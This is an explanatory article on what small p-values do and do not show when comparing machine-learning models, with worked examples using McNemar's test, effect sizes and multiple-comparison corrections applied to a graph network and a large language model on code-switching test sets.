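# What a small p-value does and does not show when comparing machine-learning models

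## What a significance test measures when two models are compared

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Spam filters and the large language models behind chatbots are both examples. To compare two models on a task, researchers usually run both on the same test set and compute a score for each. A test set is a collection of items with known answers that were not in either model's training data. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. A test set that many groups share is called a benchmark, and a public ranking of models by benchmark score is called a leaderboard.

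Two models almost never get exactly the same score. The higher-scoring model may really be better at the task, or the test set may happen to contain a few more items that suit it. Both models would score slightly differently on another thousand items of the same kind, and statisticians call this variation sampling error. A significance test measures how easily sampling error alone could produce a gap as large as the one observed. Its usual output is a single number, the p-value.

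Many machine-learning researchers compare models without a significance test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software package for comparing language models, says the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Williams (2026) mentions in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* having reviewed five papers for a recent top conference, only one of which handled the comparison satisfactorily. But a researcher who runs a sound test and gets a very small p-value can still draw conclusions that the p-value doesn't support.

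### The parts of a test

The null hypothesis, which the researcher tries to reject, is usually that the two models perform equally well on the whole population of items that the test set represents. The researcher also chooses an alternative hypothesis, such as "the models differ", "A is better" or "A is better by at least 1 point". The researcher then works out how much the gap in scores would vary from one test set to another if the null were true, and where the observed gap falls in that spread. The p-value is the probability, if the null and the test's other assumptions hold, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A big gap in either direction counts as extreme when the alternative is "the models differ", but only a gap in A's favour counts when it is "A is better".

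A result is significant when p falls below the significance level, a threshold the researcher picks, which by convention is often 0.05. At that level, a test rejects a true null, which is a false positive or type I error, at most 5% of the time. The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null when a difference of a given size exists. For a given significance level, power depends on how large the true difference is, how many items the test set has and how noisy the results are.

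A confidence interval gives similar information in the units of the score. It is a range of differences compatible with the data, computed by a method whose intervals contain the true difference at a stated rate, usually 95%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of debate about these methods, stress that the 95% describes the method. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, but any single interval either contains it or does not. Usually, a 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a p-value below 0.05 when the alternative hypothesis is that the models differ.

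Because both models are tested on the same items, a researcher can make a paired comparison, item by item. Some items are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item removes that shared difficulty. This can make a real difference between the models much easier to detect. Suppose A gets 80% of 10,000 items right and B gets 79%, and on 10% of the items exactly one of them is right. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of 10,000 items gives a p-value of about 0.08, while the paired comparison gives about 0.0016. Williams points out that the paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, mainly covers error bars for each algorithm separately, which don't account for pairing.

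### Three questions and their sources of chance

"Model A is better than model B" can mean several things, and the researcher has to settle which before choosing a test. Williams, building on a taxonomy that Thomas Dietterich published in 1998, separates three questions:

- **Two predictors on one task.** A predictor is a finished, trained model. Both models are fixed, and chance enters through the test items, which are a sample from all the items that could have been there.
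- **Two learning algorithms on one task.** A learning algorithm is the recipe that turns training data into a predictor. With other training data the same recipe yields a different predictor, so chance enters through the training set as well. The random starting weights of a neural network and the order of the training examples add more variation.
- **Two learning algorithms across many tasks.** Here the researcher wants to know which recipe tends to work better in general, and chance enters through the choice of tasks.

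The sample size, N, is the number of test items, independent training sets, or tasks, depending on the question. Suppose a team trains its new method once and a rival method once, then compares the two models on 100,000 items. N is 100,000 for the question about predictors but 1 for the question about learning algorithms, so the team cannot estimate how much the outcome would vary between training runs. A tiny p-value from the 100,000 items is good evidence that these two trained models differ, but little evidence about whether the new method would win again after retraining.

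Independent training sets are hard to get because dividing a limited supply of real data makes each set very small. Researchers often use cross-validation instead, splitting the data into parts and training repeatedly, each time holding out a different part for testing. The training sets then overlap, so the results are not independent, and an ordinary significance test on them is invalid without a correction.

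### Size, spread and sample size in one number

The paired t-test is the standard way to compare two predictors on a numerical score. For each item the researcher takes the difference between the two models' results. Write m for the mean of these differences, s for their standard deviation (how much they vary from item to item) and N for the number of items. The test statistic is

t = m / (s/√N)

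The denominator, s/√N, is the standard error, the typical amount by which the mean difference would vary from one test set to another. It shrinks as N grows because an average over more items varies less. With a large test set, p is below 0.05 when t is above about 2 or below about −2, and p gets smaller as t moves further from zero.

The same formula can be rearranged as t = (m/s) × √N. The ratio m/s is Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, which is how large a difference is. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The p-value depends on the effect size multiplied by √N, so p alone is not enough to work out the effect size.

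For example, two models might differ in accuracy by 1 percentage point and disagree on 10% of items, with model A alone right on 5.5% and model B alone right on 4.5%. Then m is 0.01 and s is about 0.316. Because each answer is either right or wrong, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. Williams recommends a different test for such data, but with thousands of items the two tests give nearly the same result. In this example, only the size of the test set varies.

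| Test items | t | p-value | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.32 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.0016 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.03 |

Model A is better by 1 point in every row, but the p-value falls from unremarkable to extremely small. A reader who saw only the p-values might think the two models in the last row were very different. The interval is far more useful. It narrows around 1 point as the number of items grows, and in the last row a reader can be fairly sure that the difference is real and no bigger than about 1.2 points.

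A larger lead may also not be significant. If one model alone is right on ten of 100 items and the other alone is right on five, the first model leads by 5 points. That lead is five times as large as the one in the table, but its p-value is about 0.2.

The p-value depends on the spread of the per-item differences as much as on the size of the average difference. With the same 1-point difference and 10,000 items, the p-value rises from 0.0016 to about 0.07 if the models disagree on 30% of items, as two unrelated systems might. It falls to about 10⁻¹² if they disagree on only 2%, as a model and a lightly retuned copy might. A developer who compares near-copies will therefore find very small p-values easy to get.

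The same arithmetic gives the power. If the true difference is 1 point, a test at the 0.05 level detects it only about 17% of the time on 1,000 items and about 89% of the time on 10,000. Reaching the conventional target of 80% takes roughly 7,800 items. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect, a problem listed in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language systems. With 1,000 items, the observed gap has to reach about 2 points to be significant, so every significant result in A's favour overstates a true 1-point difference by a factor of about two or more.

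### What a p-value is not

In March 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, describe how some twenty experts with very different views met for two days to find points they could all accept, and insist that nothing in the result is new. It has six principles:

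1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
2. It does not measure the probability that the hypothesis under study is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether p passes a threshold.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting, including how many analyses the researchers ran.
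5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. By itself, it is not a good measure of evidence for or against a hypothesis.

The table above illustrates the fifth. The second is probably the one people break most often, in two ways. A researcher gets p = 0.03 and concludes either that there is a 3% chance that the models are equally good, or that there is a 3% chance that the gap is due to chance. Neither follows. The calculation assumes that the models are equally good and that chance produced the whole gap, so its result cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true.

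A made-up case shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a team tries 1,000 changes to a model, of which 100 add 1 point of accuracy and 900 do nothing. The team tests each change on 1,000 items, with the same 10% disagreement as before, which gives a power of 17%. About 17 of the useful changes come out significant at p < 0.05, and so do about 45 of the useless ones (5% of 900). Nearly three quarters of these 62 significant results are false. With 10,000 items per test, the power rises to 89% and the false share drops to about a third. The false share depends on the power and on how many of the changes worked, and the p-value calculation uses neither.

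In explaining its sixth principle, the ASA remarks that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against the null. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert objected, in a comment under the association's announcement, Amstat News' *ASA Releases ‘Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values’* (2016), that "weak" means nothing without something to compare it to. His objection is fair, and Patra and Jha supply two comparisons. A p-value of 0.05 is about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. At that p-value, the alternative that the data favour most, out of a broad class, predicts them at most about 2.5 times as well as the null does, compared with about 14 times at p = 0.005.

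A large p-value does not show that two models are equal, either. In the first row of the table, p is 0.32, yet the interval runs from B being almost 1 point better to A being almost 3 points better. To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to say beforehand which differences are too small to matter (a region of practical equivalence) and then show that the true difference is probably that small.

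The ASA still regarded p-values as useful. In 2019 an editorial in one of its journals advised researchers to drop the phrase "statistically significant", and many readers took this for official policy. The association's president set up a task force, whose 2021 statement, reprinted in Amstat News as *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, describes p-values and significance tests as important tools that researchers should not abandon, provided they are properly applied and interpreted. The 2016 statement omits alternative hypotheses, types of error and power, which matter when comparing models. Wasserstein and Lazar note that its drafters left these out to keep it simple, though not all of them agreed with that choice.

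### "Robust" as a reading of small p-values

Two papers from 2026 contain these misreadings in a few words of interpretation, although their methods were careful. Both teams used paired tests, corrected for the number of comparisons and published the scores, which is more than many papers do.

R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, tested how well language models understand idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. In one task, sixteen models chose between a literal English translation of an expression and one that gave its intended meaning. The task covered 423 expressions on their own and 1,801 sentences containing such expressions. The team compared every pair of models with McNemar's test, a paired test based only on the items that exactly one of the two models got right. Most pairs differed significantly,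 and the team took this to imply that the differences are "robust and unlikely to have occurred by chance".

The ASA's second principle rules out the second half of that phrase. "Robust" is a separate claim, and the team's other results count against it. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy on the sentences in context, 66.51%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 62.13%. With six worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 rose to 97.98% and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 50.84%, about what coin-flipping would give. The significance tests covered only the setting without examples, so their p-values apply to new items under the same prompt and don't show whether the result would hold under a different one.

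R'baiti and colleagues also found more significant pairs among the sentences in context than among the bare expressions, and suggested that context separates the models better. It may, but the larger sample alone would produce more significant pairs. There are more than four times as many sentences as expressions, so a gap of the same size and spread gives a t about twice as large. The 1,801 sentences are also not all independent, because many come in groups of up to four built on the same expression.

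That last problem is larger in the second paper. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained a language model to suggest replies to volunteers at Sahar, a suicide-prevention chat line that works in Hebrew and Arabic. They compared its suggestions, and those of three general-purpose models without the special training, with what human counsellors had written. CARE differed significantly from all three on every measure. For one measure, the share of replies that use the same kind of support as the counsellor's, the p-values ranged from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻²³ in Hebrew and from 10⁻⁶⁹ to 10⁻⁷⁴ in Arabic. For several others the team gives p ≈ 0. In the conclusion, the team reports "strong statistical evidence for the robustness of CARE's advantage".

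The test set has 3,097 replies in Hebrew and 2,997 in Arabic, but they come from only 200 chat sessions in each language. Replies within one session share a help-seeker, a counsellor and a subject, so they probably resemble one another, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the sample size, N. In the worst case, the fifteen or so replies in a session carry no more information than one, and N drops to 200. By a rough calculation, the Hebrew p-value then rises from 10⁻¹⁹ to about 0.02, and the Arabic p-value from 10⁻⁶⁹ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The correct values lie somewhere between these and the published ones, so CARE's lead is still significant at the 0.05 level in both languages.

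The p-values also don't show how much CARE's lead varies between languages. The team used perplexity, among other measures, to gauge how far a reply departs from the counsellors' usual style (lower is closer). In Arabic, CARE scored 2.63 and the best of the other models scored 6.80, a reduction of about 61%. In Hebrew, the scores were 3.34 and 3.52, a reduction of about 5%. Both comparisons have p ≈ 0, and the team describes the two together as "a robust and consistent distinction".

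*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which presents a new design for language models, also uses strong wording but gives readers more information to check it against. The new design beat the standard one by about 0.8 points on average over 27 comparisons (nine benchmarks at three model sizes), with p = 0.037 and a Cohen's d of 0.36. The paper calls this a "reliable improvement". However, the effect size and number of comparisons imply a t of only about 1.9, and three results on the same benchmark are unlikely to be fully independent. "Reliable" suggests that the result would come out the same way again, but a single p-value just under 0.05 is not enough to establish that.

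Researchers can examine robustness directly. *Position* (Oh, 2026), which argues that claims of "state-of-the-art" performance go beyond their evidence, applies three checks to benchmarks made up of many tasks. They test whether the average lead is large relative to its variation across tasks, whether the leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether the lead would survive the removal of up to a fifth of them. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one check. Oh also repeated the checks on samples of the subjects in a 57-subject benchmark, and the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. This kind of fragility therefore does not go away with more data, whereas the p-value for any real difference keeps shrinking.

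Better wording mostly means reporting more than one number. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a protocol for evaluating language models in software engineering, calls for the estimated difference, its confidence interval, the name of the test, the p-value, the significance level and the effect size. Chandrahas's software puts most of this into one line. In its sample output, model A beats model B by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0, p = 0.002 and 1,319 items. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast the course of training runs, reports paired differences with 95% intervals and no p-values.

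### Many tests, more false positives

The 5% risk of a false positive belongs to a single test. Suppose a researcher runs m independent tests, each at significance level α, and the null hypothesis is true in all of them. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false positive, the family-wise error rate, is therefore

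1 − (1 − α)^m

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive when no real differences exist is 14% for three independent tests and 64% for twenty. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, because k models make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The nine language models in an example by Chandrahas make 36 pairs, which raises the chance to 84%. *PerfArena* (2026), a ranking of language models by the performance of the code they write, has 78 pairs for each measure, which raises it to 98%. The percentages for model pairs are approximate, because pairs that share a model are not independent.

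The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. As Williams notes, this holds whether or not the tests are independent.

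Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a test's power to detect a real difference. The two models that differ by 1 point on 10,000 items had a p-value of 0.0016, which is clearly significant for a single comparison but just misses the threshold if the pair is one of 36. The correction lowers the chance of detecting this difference from about 89% to about 49%. When Chandrahas applied a correction for 36 comparisons to published scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

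Other corrections lose less power than Bonferroni. CARE and *PerfArena* use Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the same family-wise guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer nulls. R'baiti and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected nulls. This guarantee is weaker, since when a hundred pairs come out significant at a 5% rate, a handful may well be false. No correction can make up for too little data. *PerfArena* acknowledges that its tests have little power on one of its two contests, which has only ten programming problems.

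All of these methods work only if every test is counted. A developer who tries twenty prompts and publishes the best one has run twenty comparisons, even if the paper reports one p-value. Checking the results repeatedly while the data come in has a similar effect. Patra and Jha simulated studies of an effect that did not exist, checking the data up to 100 times in each study and stopping as soon as p fell below 0.05. This produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. Under the ASA's fourth principle, which covers both cases, readers cannot interpret the reported p-values unless they know how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report.

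## A graph network and a language model on one test set: the p-value and the size of the difference

One comparison that Williams works through has a p-value just under 0.05, and its counts are simple enough to check by hand. It is between a graph neural network (GNN), which takes in points and the links between them, and a large language model. The GNN has about 2,700 adjustable parameters and the language model has 405 billion. The task is to recognise natural code-switching, where bilingual people use two languages in one sentence.

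### The task and the two models

Sterner and Teufel (2025) built the test in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* from sentences people had posted on Twitter or said in recorded conversations. They made an altered copy of each sentence by translating a word next to the point where the language changes. In one German–English pair, the original contains "maybe etwas leiser singen" (maybe sing a little quieter) and the copy contains "maybe a little leiser singen". The model has to pick the original. Random guessing would score 50%, and five bilingual participants averaged 79.4% on German–English.

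The language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, picks whichever sentence it gives the higher probability. The GNN comes from a companion paper, *Code-Switching and Syntax* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025), which tests whether grammar alone is enough for the task. For each sentence, the GNN gets two graphs, one for a translation into each language. Each point in a graph stands for a word but gives only its part of speech and original language, and the links are grammatical relations. Sterner and Teufel trained the GNN on 7,501 German–English sentence pairs, which took about two minutes, and tested it on eleven language pairs.

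On the 1,000 German–English test items, the two models did as follows:

| | Language model right | Language model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GNN right | 589 | 198 |
| GNN wrong | 159 | 54 |

Williams's table lists these counts under Danish–English, but they must belong to German–English. They add up to 1,000 and put the language model at 74.8%, which both match German–English in Sterner and Teufel's papers. The Danish–English test set in those papers has only 330 items. The same check suggests that the table also swaps Italian–English with Indonesian–English, and Turkish–English with Turkish–German. The names used here are the corrected ones. The mislabeling doesn't change any p-value, but it matters for interpretation because the GNN was trained only on German–English.

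### McNemar's test step by step

For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard significance test is McNemar's. It uses only the 357 items on which exactly one model was right. According to *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), which applies the test to two hardware platforms, a question both got right, or both got wrong, carries no information about which is better. Williams prefers a Bayesian version, which estimates how probable it is that either model is better by a meaningful margin.

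If the two models are equally accurate, each of the 357 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin flip. The expected split is about 178 or 179 each, and the actual one was 198 to 159. The test then takes four steps:

1. Take the difference between the two counts, which is 39.
2. Subtract 1, leaving 38. This "continuity correction" allows for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the curve used in the last step is smooth.
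3. Square the result and divide by the number of disagreements: 38²/357 = 1,444/357 = 4.04.
4. Look up 4.04 in the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A value this large or larger turns up about 4.4% of the time.

The p-value is therefore about 0.044 (Williams reports 0.045). The test divides by 357 because the difference between heads and tails in 357 fair flips has a standard deviation of √357, about 19, so a difference of 38 is about two standard deviations from zero.

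The result is only just significant at the 0.05 level. If one item that favored the GNN had favored the language model instead, the p-value would have been 0.057. Some of the test items are also flawed. Teufel checked 100 German–English pairs by hand and found that only 84 were genuine code-switching with a clear meaning, and that about three quarters of those were fair tests.

The p-value also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Sterner and Teufel tested these two models on the same 1,000 items and got p = 0.012. They used a permutation test, which for paired right-or-wrong answers is almost the same calculation as McNemar's, so the choice of test doesn't explain why their p-value differs. A different training run probably does. They trained the GNN three times and got an average accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 78.7% in the counts above. They also found 44 items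 that both models missed, compared with 54 above. The language model's accuracy is 74.8% in both. Training the same model in the same way can therefore give p-values that differ almost fourfold on the same test set.

### How large is the difference?

The GNN leads by 3.9 percentage points on German–English. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the formula for paired differences, runs from 0.2 to 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with a lead too small to notice and with one nearly twice the observed size. A reader can infer from the p-value of 0.044 that the interval barely excludes zero, but not where its upper end lies.

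Whether 3.9 points is a large difference depends on the comparison. The GNN makes 15% fewer errors than the language model (error rates of 21.3% and 25.2%). Williams notes that a 1-point gain removes a fifth of the errors of a model with 95% accuracy, but means much less for a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. The language model scores 4.6 points below the human participants' average, and the GNN makes up most of that gap.

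Pairing usually narrows the interval, but here treating the scores as coming from two separate test sets gives the same interval to within a tenth of a point. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both models would get about 54 of the 1,000 items wrong, and the actual number was 54. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* relies on the more usual pattern, in which models tend to succeed on the same questions and an unpaired interval is too wide. The GNN may be an exception because it works from grammar alone. At least one of the two models was right on 946 items, and Sterner and Teufel suggest building a hybrid. That may be better than choosing between them, but a test of which model is more accurate can't show this.

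Another way to express the size is the share of disagreements that the GNN won, 198 out of 357, or 55.5%. Cohen's g is the distance of this share from one half:

g = 198/357 − 1/2 = 0.055

A g of zero means that the models split their disagreements evenly, and the maximum of 0.5 means that one model won them all. Like McNemar's test, g takes no account of the items on which the models agree. The gap in accuracy does depend on them:

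gap in accuracy = 2 × g × (share of items on which the models disagree)

For German–English, the difference is 2 × 0.0546 × 0.357, or 0.039. In the next table, the 198–159 split stays the same and only the number of other items in the test set changes.

| Items in the test set | Share with disagreement | p-value | Cohen's g | Gap in accuracy, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 | 100% | 0.044 | 0.055 | 10.9 | 0.11 |
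| 1,000 | 35.7% | 0.044 | 0.055 | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

A reader given only the p-value and g could not tell these cases apart, although the gap in the top row is 28 times as large as the gap in the bottom row. A developer might see a result like the bottom row after lightly retuning a model. In the earlier example, two models differ by 1 point because one alone is right on 5.5% of items and the other alone on 4.5%. The g there is 0.05, nearly the same as for German–English, but the gap is about a quarter as large.

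The statistic g is still useful for deciding which model to trust when the two disagree, because the items they agree on are irrelevant to that question. To estimate how many more answers will be right after switching models, a reader needs the difference in accuracy and its interval.

### All eleven language pairs

On Turkish–German, the language model did much better than the GNN. Of the 216 items, the language model alone was right on 64 and the GNN alone on 30. McNemar's statistic is 33²/94 = 11.6, and p is 0.00067. The language model's accuracy was 77.3% against the GNN's 61.6%, a gap of 15.7 points. It was right on 68% of the items where only one model was right, which gives a g of 0.18. This test set is less than a quarter of the size of the German–English one, but its p-value is about 66 times smaller because the difference between the models is much larger.

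The full results follow. A positive gap means the GNN did better. The g column gives only the size of the difference, and the p-values come from McNemar's test, uncorrected for multiple testing.

| Language pair | Items | GNN | Language model | Gap in points (95% interval) | p-value | Cohen's g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 1,000 | 78.7% | 74.8% | 3.9 (0.2 to 7.6) | 0.044 | 0.055 |
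| Chinese–English | 201 | 68.7% | 67.7% | 1.0 (−8.3 to 10.2) | 0.92 | 0.011 |
| Danish–English | 330 | 75.5% | 74.5% | 0.9 (−5.8 to 7.7) | 0.86 | 0.012 |
| Italian–English | 1,000 | 76.3% | 75.5% | 0.8 (−3.0 to 4.6) | 0.72 | 0.011 |
| French–English | 1,000 | 74.1% | 75.4% | −1.3 (−5.0 to 2.4) | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| Turkish–English | 553 | 72.5% | 74.3% | −1.8 (−7.0 to 3.4) | 0.54 | 0.023 |
| Dutch–English | 1,000 | 73.7% | 75.6% | −1.9 (−5.7 to 1.9) | 0.35 | 0.026 |
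| Spanish–English | 860 | 72.9% | 75.9% | −3.0 (−7.1 to 1.1) | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| Swedish–English | 760 | 73.2% | 76.2% | −3.0 (−7.4 to 1.4) | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Indonesian–English | 1,000 | 76.2% | 79.7% | −3.5 (−7.3 to 0.3) | 0.077 | 0.047 |
| Turkish–German | 216 | 61.6% | 77.3% | −15.7 (−24.3 to −7.2) | 0.0007 | 0.181 |

The GNN leads on four language pairs and the language model on seven. Two p-values are below 0.05, one in favour of each model. With eleven independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 43%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, and only the Turkish–German p-value is below it. Holm's method gives the same result.

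Counting significant results without correction would give each model one win. That count would leave out Indonesian–English because its p-value is 0.077, even though the gap there is almost as large as the one on German–English and goes the other way. The nine results above 0.05 don't show that the models are tied, either. On Chinese–English, the interval runs from an 8-point lead for the language model to a 10-point lead for the GNN, so 201 items are far too few to tell which is ahead.

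Across all eleven test sets (7,920 items), the language model leads by 1.4 points, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.049. This result depends on which language pairs are included. The p-value rises to 0.17 without Turkish–German and falls to 0.004 without German–English, the GNN's training language pair. Williams instead treats each language pair as a single observation and uses Friedman's test, which depends only on which model won each pair. Seven wins to four gives p = 0.37. That test counts a lead of two items on Chinese–English the same as a lead of 34 on Turkish–German.

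These p-values differ because the test on the pooled items treats the eleven language pairs as fixed and weights each by its number of items, while Friedman's test treats them as a sample of the pairs that could have been included. The pairs aren't a random sample, because Sterner and Teufel's tools needed English plus a second language in Latin script and a large supply of tweets, and the two researchers then added Turkish–German and Chinese–English from existing collections of speech.

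The data support the conclusion that the language model is better on Turkish–German, probably by a wide margin. The GNN is probably better on German–English, but the evidence is weak, and Williams's own Bayesian analysis is inconclusive for that pair. For the other nine pairs, it is unclear which model is better, though the results generally favour the language model.

Sterner and Teufel suggest a reason for the pattern, which the p-values don't explain. The Turkish–German items come from transcribed speech, whereas the GNN was trained on tweets, and the grammar of code-switching may differ between the two. The Chinese–English items are also transcribed speech, and the GNN does poorly there too. It looks competitive on that pair only because the language model also has its worst result there.

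### What "small" and "medium" mean

Williams labels effect sizes using a scale from Jacob Cohen, on which a g below 0.05 is negligible, 0.05 to 0.15 is small, 0.15 to 0.25 is medium and above 0.25 is large. The German–English difference counts as small, though Williams notes that it barely qualifies, and the Turkish–German difference counts as medium.

Such labels suggest more precision than the data have. If two of the 357 German–English disagreements had gone the other way, "small" would have become "negligible". The 95% interval for the German–English g runs from almost zero to about 0.1, which covers both labels. The interval for Turkish–German runs from about 0.08 to 0.27, which covers small, medium and large.

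The same results get different labels under Cohen's other measure, d. Its value is 0.07 for German–English, which is below the cut-off for a small effect, and 0.25 for Turkish–German, which counts as small, though a 15.7-point gap in accuracy is hard to call small in any practical sense. Cohen proposed these cut-offs in a book on statistics for the behavioural sciences, and they don't account for how serious a wrong answer is in a particular application.

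The value of d also depends on what counts as one observation. In *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of a simple classifier on mammography data, calculating accuracy separately on ten parts of the data, called folds. The average difference was 2.08 points, with p = 0.052 and d = 0.71, a medium effect on Cohen's scale and close to a large one. The 3.9-point gap on German–English is nearly twice as big, but its d is 0.07. A fold's accuracy is an average over roughly a hundred cases, so it varies much less than a single right-or-wrong answer, and the same gap in points produces a far larger d. Values of d from two papers are comparable only if both were calculated over the same kind of unit.

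### How often papers report the size

Neumann and colleagues also reviewed all 69 articles that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2017 and found 17 that used a classification method, meaning a model that sorts items into categories. Eight of the 17 used no significance test. The other nine focused on whether p was below 0.05, and none of them gave an effect size or the power of the test. Only two gave the p-value together with the name of the test and the significance level. The review covers one journal in one year, almost a decade ago, so it is weak evidence about current practice, but the articles were not selected as bad examples.

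To see how much the omission matters, they compared six classifiers on 50 data sets using 10, 20 and 30 folds, and ran 1,509 t-tests. They then looked for cases where the p-value and the effect size seemed to disagree. With 10 folds, 8.8% of comparisons on average were not significant but had a medium effect. With 30 folds, 9.6% were significant but had a small effect. The two measures hardly disagreed with 20 folds, and they suggested that researchers who want agreement could use that number. They left the explanation to future work.

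In a paired t-test, t equals Cohen's d multiplied by √N, where N is the number of folds. The number of folds therefore determines the smallest d that is significant at the 0.05 level, which is about 0.72 for 10 folds, 0.47 for 20 and 0.37 for 30. Cohen's convention puts the start of a medium effect at 0.5, so with 20 folds nearly every significant result also counts as at least medium. This overlap between two conventions is a coincidence and no reason to prefer 20 folds. An uncorrected t-test on cross-validation folds is unreliable whatever their number.

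The advice to report power needs a similar caution. Neumann and colleagues calculated the power of the mammography test by assuming that the true difference was equal to the observed 2.08 points. They got 49% and took this as a sign that the sample was too small. But any result with a p-value near 0.05 gives a power of about 50% when calculated this way, so the figure adds almost nothing to the p-value. Power is informative when researchers calculate it for a difference that would matter, preferably before running the test.

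Some recent papers do state the limits of their significance tests. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, compares all 28 pairs of eight models using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. On one measure, 17 pairs differ significantly, and a note beside the table warns that these counts do not show how large the differences are. Where a measure has no significant pairs, the paper treats the evidence as insufficient and does not conclude that the models are equivalent.

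Ignoring the size of a difference can also let useless changes through. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a study of what improves or harms such models' performance, tested its own methods on 53 edits that had no content and so should not have helped. A screening rule with no minimum effect size passed 12 of them.

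## One result tested against different alternative hypotheses

The GNN's 3.9-point lead on German–English gave p = 0.044 in a test of "the models perform equally well" against "they differ". Someone choosing between the two models usually has a more specific claim in mind: that the GNN is better, that it is better by enough to justify switching, or that it is so close to the language model that its lower cost decides the choice. Testing each claim as the alternative hypothesis on the same 1,000 answers gives p-values from 0.005 to 0.28.

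All the tests below use the 3.9-point gap and its standard error. The per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.596, and dividing this by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.01885, or 1.885 points. For each test, the researcher subtracts the edge of the null hypothesis (its value closest to the alternative) from 3.9 and divides by 1.885. The result, z, is a distance in standard errors, which the researcher converts into a p-value using the normal curve.

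| Alternative hypothesis | Null hypothesis | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models differ | The gap is zero | 3.9/1.885 = 2.07 | 0.04 |
| The GNN is better | The GNN is no better | 3.9/1.885 = 2.07 | 0.02 |
| The GNN is better by at least 1 point | Its lead is below 1 point | (3.9 − 1)/1.885 = 1.54 | 0.06 |
| The GNN is less than 1 point worse | It is at least 1 point worse | (3.9 + 1)/1.885 = 2.60 | 0.005 |
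| The models are within 5 points of each other | The gap is 5 points or more, either way | (3.9 − 5)/1.885 = −0.58 | 0.28 |
| The models are within 8 points of each other | The gap is 8 points or more, either way | (3.9 − 8)/1.885 = −2.17 | 0.015 |

The first p-value is 0.039 before rounding, not 0.044, because this calculation leaves out the continuity correction in McNemar's test.

### Directions and margins

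In a one-sided test the p-value halves, from 0.039 to 0.019, because the normal curve is symmetric and only one of its tails counts. If the researcher had tested "the language model is better" instead, the same data would have given a p-value of 0.98. Williams uses a two-sided test because the difference could go either way. A one-sided test makes sense when a result in the other direction would lead to the same decision as no difference, as when a team will replace its current model only if the new one is better.

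"Better" includes a lead of a hundredth of a point. A team that has to pay for the switch may want a lead of at least 1 point, and this minimum is a superiority margin. The null then covers every gap below 1 point, the observed lead is only 2.9 points beyond its edge, and p rises to 0.06. The best estimate of the lead is still 3.9 points, but at the 0.05 level the data cannot exclude a lead smaller than 1 point. The largest margin they do support is 0.8 points, which is 3.9 − 1.645 × 1.885. (The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of the normal curve.)

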